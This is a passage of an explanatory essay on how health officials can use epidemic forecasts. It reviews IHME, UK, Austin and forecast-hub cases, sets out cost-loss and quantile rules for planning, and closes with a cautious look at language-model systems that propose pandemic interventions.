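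Epidemiologists had objected well before then. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, argued that a curve based on Wuhan assumes a response like Wuhan's, and China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, after only 17 deaths. They also found the projections unstable. On March 27, IHME projected 10,243 deaths in New York, and three days later it projected 15,546. Jewell and colleagues thought the model might be reliable for short-term projections, but the statistician Sally Cripps told reporters that it failed at those too. Her team found that the next day's actual deaths fell outside the model's 95% interval 70% of the time.

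Theo Vos of IHME replied that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". This was true for New York, where the first interval ran from 5,167 to 26,444. But a hospital that planned on the central number would have had to raise its plans by half in three days. Murray answered in Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy* that "all models are flawed" and that IHME's had come closest.

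The philosopher Andrew Schroeder offered a better defense in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021). He argues that IHME had published a scenario projection and that nearly everyone mistook it for a forecast. The heading on the website included the words "assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The model assumed that within seven days every state would close its schools and non-essential businesses and order people to stay at home, and that it would keep these rules until May 30. Many states never did. On this reading, 60,000 deaths was close to a best case, and the White House misused the projection by citing it to support much weaker measures. The US had 107,000 deaths by the end of May. If the projection was right, Schroeder calculates, the failure to impose strict measures caused about 47,000 of those deaths.

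Schroeder, a former visiting fellow at IHME who had worked with Murray, admits that IHME encouraged the confusion. Murray called the projection a forecast, and the website offered it to hospitals preparing for a surge, which need to know how many patients will come. The defense also can't explain the errors that Cripps found, because a wrong assumption about distancing in May has almost no effect on a forecast of tomorrow's deaths.

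IHME deserves some blame for making an early reopening easier to defend, but it is much less clear that a better projection would have prevented one. The president had talked about reopening by Easter before IHME's website existed, and Murray publicly warned on April 12 that reopening too soon would cause more deaths. Officials could also have looked at the projection's 95% interval. In mid-April, one version had a central projection of 68,000 deaths by early August, with an interval from 30,188 to 175,965. The 125,000 deaths recorded by July 1 were within that range.

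Hawaii used the same model to decide whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention center into extra hospital space. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* explains that state officials had few or no epidemiologists to advise them and turned to IHME because anyone could use its website. Hawaii had fewer than five deaths, too few for IHME to estimate how many hospital patients to expect for each death, so IHME applied an average from the seven US locations with the most cases. A forecast for a small state early in an epidemic may use very little data from that state.

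### Britain's chart of 4,000 deaths a day

At a televised press conference on October 31, 2020, Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart in which daily deaths in England rose as high as 4,000 during the winter. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced there that a second lockdown of England would start on November 5.

The chart showed scenario projections from four research groups, all of which used models of transmission, not machine learning. The highest projection came from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge. The slide's title labelled them "early working analysis", with the condition "if no changes in policy or behaviour". In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street* press conference, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said the projections were preliminary work on a deliberately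 pessimistic scenario for hospital planning. In that scenario, each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others and England's local restrictions would have minimal effect.

Because of the lockdown, the scenario behind the figure of 4,000 never happened. But the groups had made their projections at least three weeks earlier, so anyone could check the first few weeks. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, used software to read the values for November 1 off the chart.

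| Group | Projected deaths on November 1 |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| University of Warwick | 234 |
| Actual average | Just over 200 |

The two lowest projections were fairly good, but the one that made the headlines was already four or five times too high. Its modelers had since produced a lower version, which Vallance didn't show. A BBC report, *Covid*, said Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, were understood to have used the same chart in the meetings that led to the lockdown.

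Ministers had much better evidence. The Cabinet Office's *Prime Minister's Briefing 30th October 2020* (2020) reported 1,273 hospital admissions in England and Wales on October 27, up 23% in a week. Daily deaths in the UK had risen from 189 to 280 in a week, and the estimated doubling time in England was 17 days. At that rate, deaths would have passed 1,000 a day around November 28 but would not have reached 4,000 until about New Year. The briefing also labeled confidence in most of the data as high, moderate or low. One chart showed officials how uncertain even recent case numbers were, giving three figures for new cases in England on October 16: 17,719 from testing, 25,410 from a symptom-tracking app and 49,700 from a household survey.

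Ferguson added that the government's separate six-week projections still showed more deaths and hospital demand in the second wave than in the first. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that officials found an error in these projections too and cut the upper end for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000.

The case for acting didn't depend on either chart. In 2025 the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the government had acted too late. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the inquiry thought a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second national lockdown. So the old projection probably didn't cause a bad decision, but it made a defensible one look dishonest. The UK Statistics Authority criticized the government's lack of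 transparency, and Vallance apologized to members of Parliament for any confusion. The government published the sources for the slides three days late, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*.

The row also distracted from a warning that had proved too mild. In September, critics had attacked Whitty for saying there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November. The microbiologist Simon Clarke pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) that England and Wales had already registered 1,397 deaths in the last week of October, or about 200 a day. He complained that the outdated projections had "muddied the waters".

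### Austin's staged alerts

Austin is the best-documented case of a city using a model well. It had alert stages and a daily forecast, and it used them in different ways.

The alert stages depended on reported admissions, not on a forecast. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the city tightened or relaxed its restrictions when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions crossed a threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds with a mechanistic model, not machine learning. They simulated 300 possible epidemics and looked for thresholds that would keep intensive care units (ICUs) within capacity in at least 95% of them, with as few days of strict measures as possible. They then compared the chosen thresholds with other rules in 300 new simulations.

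| Rule for changing stages | Chance of exceeding ICU capacity | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, based on hospital admissions | 2.7% | 14 |
| France, based on ICU beds occupied | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard Global Health Institute, based on new cases | 0% | 42 |

The comparison favored Austin's rule because the researchers had chosen its thresholds with the same model. The results still illustrate the risk of waiting for ICU beds to fill, since by then many of the next patients are already infected.

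In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated the thresholds, and the city lowered them. City leaders delayed the announcement until hospitalizations began to rise, because they feared an unexplained change would undermine public trust. The city entered the strictest stage on December 23. On January 12, 2021, the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190, ten below the revised capacity estimate.

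The daily forecast extended three weeks ahead. It came from a related transmission model that used cellphone location data to track changes in people's movements (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*). Officials saw the probability that the epidemic was growing, along with 100 simulated paths for admissions, hospital patients and ICU patients. City leaders used these projections in decisions such as imposing mask rules and opening a temporary hospital in a convention center on January 9. The forecasts had pointed to a possible shortage of ICU beds rather than ordinary ones. Most temporary hospitals can't provide intensive care, so the new site could relieve the ICUs only indirectly.

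In a retrospective test, the 95% intervals contained 93% of the daily counts of hospital patients one week ahead and 88% three weeks ahead. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially at the peaks. Fox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because officials responded to the forecasts. As admissions climbed, city leaders publicized the pessimistic numbers and tightened restrictions, and the largest errors came shortly afterward. This explanation is plausible, but many models overshoot at peaks even when nobody acts on them. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

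It is also hard to show that the system saved lives. By March 22, 2021, Austin's Travis County had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, 120 in Houston's county and 143 in Dallas's. The Austin area also spent fewer days than any other part of Texas under the state restrictions that applied when hospitals became too full. But Yang and colleagues don't adjust the death rates for differences in age, health or income. The timing is also unclear. Fox and colleagues estimate that each infected person was probably still infecting at least one other until January 18, six days after ICU demand had peaked. Austin's mayor and chief medical officer co-authored both studies, so the accounts of the system's usefulness come partly from the people who ran it.

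The city deserves credit for tying restrictions to a number that hospitals reported every day and using the less certain forecasts for preparation and public warnings. It also changed the thresholds when the hospitals lost ICU capacity, before the winter surge.

### Google's forecasts for every county

In August 2020, Google Cloud and the Harvard Global Health Institute began publishing the year's main machine-learning forecasts, which were free and covered US states and counties, initially 14 days ahead. Google's model was structured as a transmission model, but it used machine learning to estimate from data how quickly people moved from one stage of infection to the next.

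Google's model was fairly accurate by the standards of the time. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) compares its forecasts of state deaths 12 days ahead with IHME's, for only six dates between May and September 2020. Google's average error was smaller every time, by 12% on May 5 and by 66% on August 25. Most of the comparison is with a newer IHME model than the curve that the White House had used in April. IHME replaced that curve on May 4 with a hybrid that included a transmission model, according to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*.

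Published examples of a county opening beds or moving staff because of these forecasts are hard to find, though the forecasts would have appealed to county health officers because few counties could build their own. Hawaii's experience with IHME suggests that a forecast being free and easy to get isn't a good reason to rely on it. Lopez and colleagues also found that most case models did worse in small counties.

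### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a study of emergency medical services, quotes their list of causes, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that were too sensitive to small changes, lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. Several of these fit the cases above. IHME assumed that American states would behave like Wuhan, and the British government showed the highest of four projections after its modelers had lowered it.

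Modelers often reply that the frightening early numbers were conditional. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* makes this argument against similar criticism from Vikram Patel, a Harvard professor of public health. The largest projected death tolls assumed that nobody intervened, and dire predictions can themselves change behavior. Both points are correct, but a modeler could use them to excuse any forecast that was too high. They explain the error only if behavior or policy changed before the forecast went wrong. They don't explain the error in the British projection, which was several times too high before the lockdown began.

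The dispute is easier to settle for forecasts that teams submitted every week. For cases, the critics were largely right. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models on CDC's list did no better than assuming cases would stay the same, and a third did no better than extending a straight line. Errors grew as the pandemic went on. The study warns that publishing such models on CDC's website risks giving them official approval, and CDC eventually stopped posting case forecasts. The study also found no advantage for ensembles, whereas Lopez and colleagues found that ensembles did best. The results may differ because the first study scored only the forecasts' central numbers, not their intervals.

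CDC's ensemble forecast deaths well, and several individual models had good central forecasts, so it is too strong to say that forecasts of deaths failed. In Colonna and colleagues' study of 2021, the typical model's forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead were off by only 14% on average in the typical state, usually because they were too low, although errors in single weeks were much larger. IHME's model, which its researchers had rebuilt several times since April 2020, was one of the four with the best central forecasts. An official who had permanently rejected IHME's forecasts after that spring would have missed this improvement.

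None of these studies measured whether forecasts changed what officials did or what happened to patients. To find that out, researchers would need to compare places that used a forecast with similar places that didn't. Austin's death rates are the closest evidence here, but they are a weak substitute for that comparison. A state could run a better test at modest cost by giving a new forecast to half of its hospitals, chosen at random, for one winter. It could then compare how often the hospitals in each group ran short of nurses or paid for nurses they didn't need.

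### Who uses forecasts, and how people read them

Surveys of health officials are small and old. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling in Public Health* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of members of three national public health organizations, which only 39 people answered. Of these, 18 used models in their work, 25 knew that influenza forecasts existed and 8 had direct contact with modelers. Nearly all wanted better communication with modelers. With so few answers, the share using models could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than the reported 46%. People interested in modeling were probably also more likely to reply. The pandemic has surely made forecasts more familiar since then, but that doesn't show that officials use them well.

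Most experiments on chart reading have involved members of the public. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants used temperature forecasts to decide whether to send out blankets. The forecasts were shown as *quantile dotplots*, in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability. If a dotplot of next week's admissions has 20 dots and three are above a hospital's capacity, the chance of running out of beds is 15%. Readers can count dots more easily than they can judge the edge of a shaded band.

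The researchers also varied how confident the forecasters said they were. Participants made more cautious choices when the forecasters said they were less sure. When participants were told nothing about confidence, they made riskier choices than they should have. Some people always sent the blankets, or never did, whatever the chart showed. A health department could therefore add a sentence about confidence to its charts, such as a note that hospitals in the state have been reporting late, but it shouldn't assume that every reader will act on it.

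A line through the middle of a forecast can also mislead. Jewell and colleagues wanted IHME to remove the central curve and show only the range around it, because the curve made the projections look more precise than they were. Austin's dashboard came closer to this by drawing 100 possible paths. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* warns that a communicator may inadvertently pick a chart that makes the danger look smaller.

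*From content to context*, a study based on British interviews about newspaper charts of COVID-19 data, found that people often trusted a chart because it agreed with what they already believed. Medical professionals frequently checked the charts against what they had seen at work. The participants weren't making policy, but something similar may have happened in the White House in April 2020, when officials who wanted to reopen the economy could point to a projection of 60,000 deaths.

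Neither the blanket experiment nor the interviews tested whether health officials trust a computer's forecast more than they should. A department can check this among its own staff by having them write down how many admissions they expect before they open the weekly forecast, then record any change to that estimate afterward. By spring, the department will know how often staff changed their estimates after seeing the forecast, and whether the changes brought them closer to the reported number.

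## How should a forecast enter a decision?

A forecast can improve a decision only if a different forecast would have led to a different decision, so it makes sense to start with the decision. Before opening the week's forecast, an official can write down what the department can change, the last date on which the change would still help, and what harm an error in either direction would do. The official then needs the forecast for the week in which the change would take effect. If no forecast is accurate enough that far ahead, the official has to decide on other grounds.

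### When to act

Suppose that temporary nurses for two weeks cost a hospital $100,000. If weekly admissions exceed 1,300, they would save the hospital $400,000 in canceled operations, overtime and harm to patients. Hiring them costs $100,000 whatever happens, and it averts an average loss of $400,000 times the probability of exceeding 1,300. It is therefore worthwhile if that probability is above 25%. In general, if $C$ is the cost of acting and $L$ is the loss that acting would avert, the hospital should act when the probability $p$ satisfies

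$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A chart with a median and a shaded band doesn't show this probability, but officials can narrow it to a range using the quantiles in the hub files. If 1,300 lies between a forecast's 0.85 and 0.90 quantiles, the probability of exceeding it is between 10% and 15%, which is too low to justify hiring the nurses. $L$ includes only the loss that the action would prevent, so if the nurses could avert only half of the $400,000, the threshold would rise to 50%.

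Few departments know these costs exactly. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* applies the same rule to dengue outbreaks, where the costs were also unknown. It compares using the forecast with never acting and with acting every month, across a range of ratios. A department can also work with a range. If the probability of a surge is 60% and every plausible ratio of cost to loss is between 15% and 40%, the department doesn't need to settle the exact ratio, because the probability is higher than all of them.

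The decision can depend on whose losses go into the ratio. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* derives two sets of warnings from the same forecasts, one using the losses of a typical user and the other using the forecaster's own. At the three highest of eight forecast levels, the user's losses lead to a red warning and the forecaster's to an amber one. Based on its own losses, the forecaster would never issue a red warning, because it loses a lot from false alarms and the highest forecasts are very uncertain. A health department is in a similar position, because it takes the criticism for a false alarm while nursing home residents bear much of the harm from a missed surge.

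Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, start from a more general version of the rule and ask how poor data affect the timing of action. In their simplest model, infections grow or shrink at a steady rate $r$, and a share $\rho$ of them appear as reported cases after a delay $\tau$. When an epidemic is growing, reported cases reach an alert threshold later than infections do, by

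$$\frac{1}{r}\log\frac{1}{\rho}+\tau$$

If infections double every week, only half are reported, and reports arrive a week late, the alert comes two weeks late, with one week due to incomplete reporting and one to the delay. When the epidemic is shrinking, the two errors work in opposite directions, because incomplete reporting makes reported cases fall below the threshold too early and the delay makes them fall below it too late. If infections halve every week, with the same reporting rate and delay, the errors cancel exactly. In simulations of COVID-19, the average lag was more than six times as long when infections were rising as when they were falling.

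Parag and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveillance data support decisions to relax measures much better than decisions to start them, which may justify starting early. That is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden. Their conclusion is less reassuring about relaxing, because the errors from under-reporting and reporting delays cancel only at certain values. If a quarter of infections are reported instead of half, cases fall below the threshold a week before infections do, and an official who relies on case counts will relax too soon. Setting the threshold in reported admissions avoids this part of the problem as long as the reported share stays the same.

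### How much capacity to plan

For a decision about quantity, the official needs a quantile of the forecast. Suppose a hospital's forecast of the beds it will need for influenza patients is bell-shaped, with a median of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. A missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one. The hospital should keep adding beds until the next one is nine times as likely to stay empty as to be used, which happens at the 90th percentile. In general, the right quantile is

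$$\frac{\text{cost of a missing bed}}{\text{cost of a missing bed}+\text{cost of an idle bed}}$$

Here that is 9/10, and the 90th percentile of the forecast is 226 beds. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule as $1-C/L$, where the hospital pays $C$ for every bed and loses $L$ for every patient who can't have one. If $C$ is $1,000 and $L$ is $10,000, an idle bed wastes $1,000 and a missing one costs a net $9,000, so the answer is again 0.9.

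The table shows how the plan depends on the costs and on the spread of the forecast.

| Cost of a missing bed, relative to an idle one | Quantile | Beds, standard deviation 20 | Beds, standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 80% | 217 | 234 |
| 9 | 90% | 226 | 251 |
| 19 | 95% | 233 | 266 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 239 | 278 |

A hospital that plans for the median forecast treats an idle bed as being as bad as a missing one, and it will run short half the time. Planning for the top of a 95% interval treats a missing bed as 39 times as bad as an idle one, and few managers would deliberately choose either ratio.

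The forecast's spread can affect the number of beds to prepare more than the exact costs do. Changing the cost ratio from 4 to 19 adds 16 beds to the plan, while doubling the standard deviation from 20 to 40 at a ratio of 9 adds 25. An overconfident forecast can therefore leave a hospital with too few beds. If the true standard deviation is 40 and the hospital prepares 226 beds, its risk of a shortage is 26% instead of 10%, and the average shortage is about six beds instead of one.

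The hospital will also budget too little for idle and missing beds. Based on the forecast, it expects them to cost as much as 35 idle beds on average, but the true average is 88. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which examines decisions that depend on the weather, uses *decision calibration* to mean how closely a user's expected costs match the actual costs. A hospital can check this at the end of the winter by comparing the costs it expected with those it incurred.

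Hub forecasts give weekly admissions, so a hospital first has to convert them into the number of beds it needs. If it admits 280 influenza patients a week, or 40 a day, and they stay an average of five days, it needs about 200 beds. If they stay an average of six days, it needs 240, more than the 226 in the plan. The bed forecast should therefore include uncertainty about both admissions and length of stay.

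### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

A state with a fixed stock of ventilators must decide how to divide it among hospitals. Gerding and colleagues show that the division with the smallest expected shortage gives every hospital the same probability of running short. If one hospital has a 30% chance of running short and another has a 10% chance, moving a ventilator from the second to the first reduces the expected shortage. The state should therefore give each hospital the same quantile of its own demand forecast, choosing the quantile at which the allocations add up to the stock.

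The *allocation score* measures how well such a division would have worked. It is the number of patients who would have gone without, minus the number who would have gone without even if officials had known the needs in advance. In one of the researchers' examples, a forecast predicts four times as much need in the second of two places, so officials send two of their ten units to the first and eight to the second. The actual needs turn out to be one and ten. Two patients in the second place go without, but a perfect division would still have left one without, so the score is 1. If the forecast had been twice as high in both places, the division and the score would have been the same. A forecast can therefore score well by getting the relative needs right, even if the total is badly wrong.

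Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 admissions during the first Omicron wave. They imagined that officials had 15,000 units to divide among the states on each forecast day, and that every new patient needed one. The table shows averages over 13 weeks. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Basis for dividing the supply | Patients who went without avoidably | WIS |
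|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Each state's population | 464 | Not applicable |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline | 594 | 93 |

Only the hub's ensemble did better than dividing the supply by population, reducing the avoidable shortage by 16%. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best weighted interval score (WIS) but would have led to a worse division than population shares. In some weeks, the rankings by WIS and by allocation score differed even more. For January 3, 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Using its forecast would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

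This was a hypothetical exercise covering one wave, and the score ignores fairness. The choice of 15,000 units also affects the results, because the division matters most when supply is close to total need, and every division does about equally well when there is far too much or far too little. But any state can repeat the comparison with population shares. A state that now divides supplies by population should check whether a forecast would have done better last winter before it switches.

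### Which decisions suit a weekly forecast

Gerding and colleagues limit their method to resources that don't change how many people fall ill, such as beds, oxygen and ventilators. Officials can sort their own decisions by the same condition. Opening a ward has almost no effect on next week's admissions, so the forecast remains valid after the hospital acts on it. Closing schools, however, is meant to reduce infections, and if that works, a forecast that assumed schools would stay open will be too high.

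| Decision | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary staff and extra beds | Good | The number of patients doesn't depend on the decision, and the hospital can reverse it quickly |
| Test kits and protective equipment | Good | Unused stock usually keeps for later |
| Postponing elective surgery | Fair | The hospital can reverse it, but patients bear the cost of a false alarm |
| Closing schools or businesses | Poor | It changes the outcome, and much of the benefit comes after the forecast ends |
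| Lifting restrictions | Poor | The predicted decline may depend on keeping them |
| Announcing that the worst is over | Poor | Forecasts are least reliable near turning points, and people may drop precautions |

For the last three decisions, a weekly forecast can still show how urgent the situation is. But an official considering a closure needs to know what would happen with it and without it, which requires scenario projections and evidence that closures work. In *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, Bajrai and Azhar (2026) likewise point out that evidence of a climate-related health risk isn't evidence that a particular response will reduce it. When certainty is low, they recommend starting with cheap preparations that would be useful anyway, and they recommend requiring stronger local evidence for costly or disruptive measures. They acknowledge that there is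 still little evidence on how well forecast-triggered responses work.

The nurse example shows why reversible steps are valuable. Suppose the hospital can put the nurses on standby for $10,000, then decide next week whether to pay the $100,000 to hire them. If next week's data settles whether a surge is coming and the nurses can still arrive in time, standby is better than doing nothing when the probability of a surge is above 3.3%, and better than hiring immediately when it is below 90%. Another week of data will rarely settle the question completely, so the true range is narrower. Standby is useless if waiting uses up the remaining usable lead time.

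### A working procedure

Each week, a department can go through the first five steps below in perhaps half an hour. It should do the seventh in the autumn, before the season starts.

1. Check how complete the data are. On its page for February 11, 2026, CDC listed 26 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the nation as a whole as having fewer than 80% of hospitals reporting. Being on such a list is therefore common, and a sudden drop from a state's usual share is more worrying. If reporting has dropped, get a nowcast or wait for the official count before acting on the forecast.

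2. Count how often the 95% intervals missed in the past eight weeks, for your own state and the horizon you use. If the intervals are reliable and the misses are independent, two or more misses will happen only about 6% of the time, so two should make you cautious. No misses is weak reassurance. Intervals that really contain only 80% of outcomes will get through eight weeks without a miss about one time in six.

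3. Compare the forecast's recent errors with those of the baseline. If repeating the latest number would have worked as well, plan from the latest number with a generous margin.

4. Look at wastewater, emergency department visits and test positivity. Lopez and colleagues advise officials to use a broad set of indicators, though they didn't test whether this leads to better decisions. These signals are probably most useful for finding faults. If reported admissions are falling while emergency visits and positivity are rising, some hospitals may not have reported, or the epidemic may be turning. In that case, plan for a higher quantile until the conflict is resolved.

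5. Choose the cheapest step that keeps the later options open, and set a date for reviewing it.

6. Before the outcome is known, record the date of the forecast, the probability you used, the costs you assumed and what you decided. An event with a probability of 15% should happen about one time in seven, so one unlucky week doesn't show that the decision was bad. After a few winters, the records will show whether events that the forecasts put at 15% happened about that often.

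7. Decide in advance when to stop relying on the forecast, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub didn't do. A state could stop after two misses in eight weeks, after a large drop in hospital reporting, or when the supplier changes the model. It should also choose a fallback, such as Austin's thresholds for reported admissions, and a condition for using the forecast again. Over a long winter, even reliable intervals will sometimes break the two-miss rule by chance, so the fallback has to be one the state can live with for a few weeks.

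### Should an expert adjust the forecast?

An experienced epidemiologist will sometimes think the forecast is wrong. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how human forecasts compare with models, although it didn't test whether experts can improve a machine-learning forecast by adjusting it. Over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, 90 volunteers used a website to forecast the UK's weekly cases and deaths. Twenty-one described themselves as experts, and most of the 90 submitted only one forecast.

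Two weeks ahead, the combined forecast of human volunteers was about as good as the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. Its weighted interval score was 5% worse for cases and 6% worse for deaths on the natural scale, but 9% and 3% better on the log scale. The hub's ensemble included the human forecast, so the true difference may be somewhat larger. The volunteers could also consult models.

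People and models both predicted too few cases early in the summer and far too many just after the July peak. For each, the 90% intervals contained only 9 of the 13 reported case counts. This study gives officials little reason to expect that human judgment will correct a model at a turning point.

The volunteers could also forecast $R_t$, a measure of transmission, and let a program convert it into cases and deaths. The resulting death forecasts had a WIS about twice as bad as the hub's, and their 90% intervals contained only 6 of the 13 outcomes. The volunteers could see the cases that their $R_t$ implied but not the deaths. The program also assumed that the share of cases ending in death would stay constant, although vaccination and a new variant were changing it. Anyone who adjusts a model's input should therefore be able to see how the change affects the number the decision depends on.

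Self-described experts estimated uncertainty somewhat better than the other forecasters. Their 90% intervals for cases contained 10 of 13 outcomes, compared with 7 for the others. But combining everyone's forecasts gave a better weighted interval score than using either group alone. These findings are tentative because the numbers are small and the study's own researchers supplied 22% of the forecasts.

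An expert has a good reason to adjust a forecast when he or she has information that the model lacks, for example that a large hospital has stopped reporting. A general feeling that the number looks too high is a much weaker reason. The department should keep the original forecast, record the adjusted one with the reason, and score both in the spring. It should be especially reluctant to let anyone narrow the forecast's range, because the ranges in the UK study were already too narrow for cases, in both the human and the model forecasts.

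### How to word a forecast for the public

CDC's February 2026 page rightly gives a range and the week it applies to, and warns that the forecasts may not reliably predict rapid changes and that their accuracy had declined during such changes that season. But like CDC's November forecast, it calls its range (4,100 to 24,000 admissions) "likely" without giving a probability. It also predicts that admissions "will likely decrease", and readers can't tell whether "likely" means the same thing in both places.

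Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, offer a checklist of 19 items known as EPIFORGE, which they developed with a panel of 46 modelers and users of models. It is a standard for research papers, but several items would also improve a public notice. Researchers should justify the length of the forecast, explain its uncertainty in nontechnical terms and describe its weaknesses. A state health department with a median forecast of 1,000 admissions might write:

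> Hospitals in our state admitted 940 people with influenza last week. We expect about 1,000 in the week ending December 19. According to our models, there is a 95% chance that the number will be between 700 and 1,400, but ranges like this have included the actual number in 17 of the past 20 weeks, and they have usually been wrong when flu was rising or falling quickly. Some hospitals have not yet reported, so last week's number may go up. We are not forecasting beyond December 19 because our longer forecasts have been unreliable. Hospitals are preparing extra beds in case admissions are near the top of the range. We will update this forecast next Friday.

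The notice separates what hospitals reported from what the department expects. It gives the models' probability next to their actual record, so readers can see that 95% is optimistic. Mentioning the extra beds shows that the department takes the upper end seriously without presenting it as the most likely outcome. If the number comes from a scenario projection, the notice should state the assumption in the same sentence, because people will repeat the number without the footnote.

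The same care applies to good news. A department that announces "the peak has passed" is forecasting the rest of the season, and should have evidence that extends that far. Saying "admissions have fallen for two weeks" only describes the data so far, which later reports may revise.

### Language models that recommend interventions

Some researchers want AI systems to choose the response as well as predict the epidemic. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes measures such as masking, testing or closures. A neural network trained on past epidemics predicts each proposal's effects, and the language model uses these predictions to improve its later choices. In a test based on US COVID-19 data, the system's choices led to 59% fewer hospitalizations over eight weeks than the measures states had used.

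Those hospitalizations were simulated, since nobody can rerun the Omicron wave with different policies. The 59% therefore depends on the neural network correctly predicting the policies' effects. The researchers checked their results for an artificial COVID-19 epidemic in a separate simulator, where the reduction was 26%, compared with 22% in the neural network. This is evidence that the system wasn't merely exploiting errors in the network. But the same simulator had generated the network's training data, so the check can't show that either one behaves like a real population.

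Other results in the paper are reasons for caution. The neural networks' 95% intervals contained only about 68% of outcomes. When the system applied what it had learned from Omicron to a simulated first wave, outcomes became 12% worse, because it predicted little benefit from stricter measures. A system used at the start of a new pandemic would likewise have been trained on earlier outbreaks. Memon and colleagues say that their tests can't replace evaluation in live use, and they intend the system to advise officials, who would make the final decisions.

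In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each state its own language model. The models exchanged information and scheduled travel between states over the coming weeks, without reducing the total. In simulations of 2020, this led to 39% fewer infections and 27% fewer deaths across the states than actually occurred.

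The simulation assumes that travelers follow the plan's schedule. A governor probably could not make 5,000 people from one state arrive this week and 15,000 three weeks later. The plan is also based on the total travel in each period, which officials in 2020 could only have estimated. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect compliance, politics and logistics could reduce the real effect. Both studies also tested language models on a pandemic that the models' training data probably covered.

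For now, a department could reasonably use such a system to list options and look for objections to a plan officials have drafted. It could test the system's recommendations more fairly by collecting them every week for a winter, dated and sealed, while officials made their own decisions. Reviewers could then check whether any were illegal, impossible or badly timed. Because officials wouldn't have acted on the recommendations, reviewers still wouldn't know how many hospitalizations they would have prevented.
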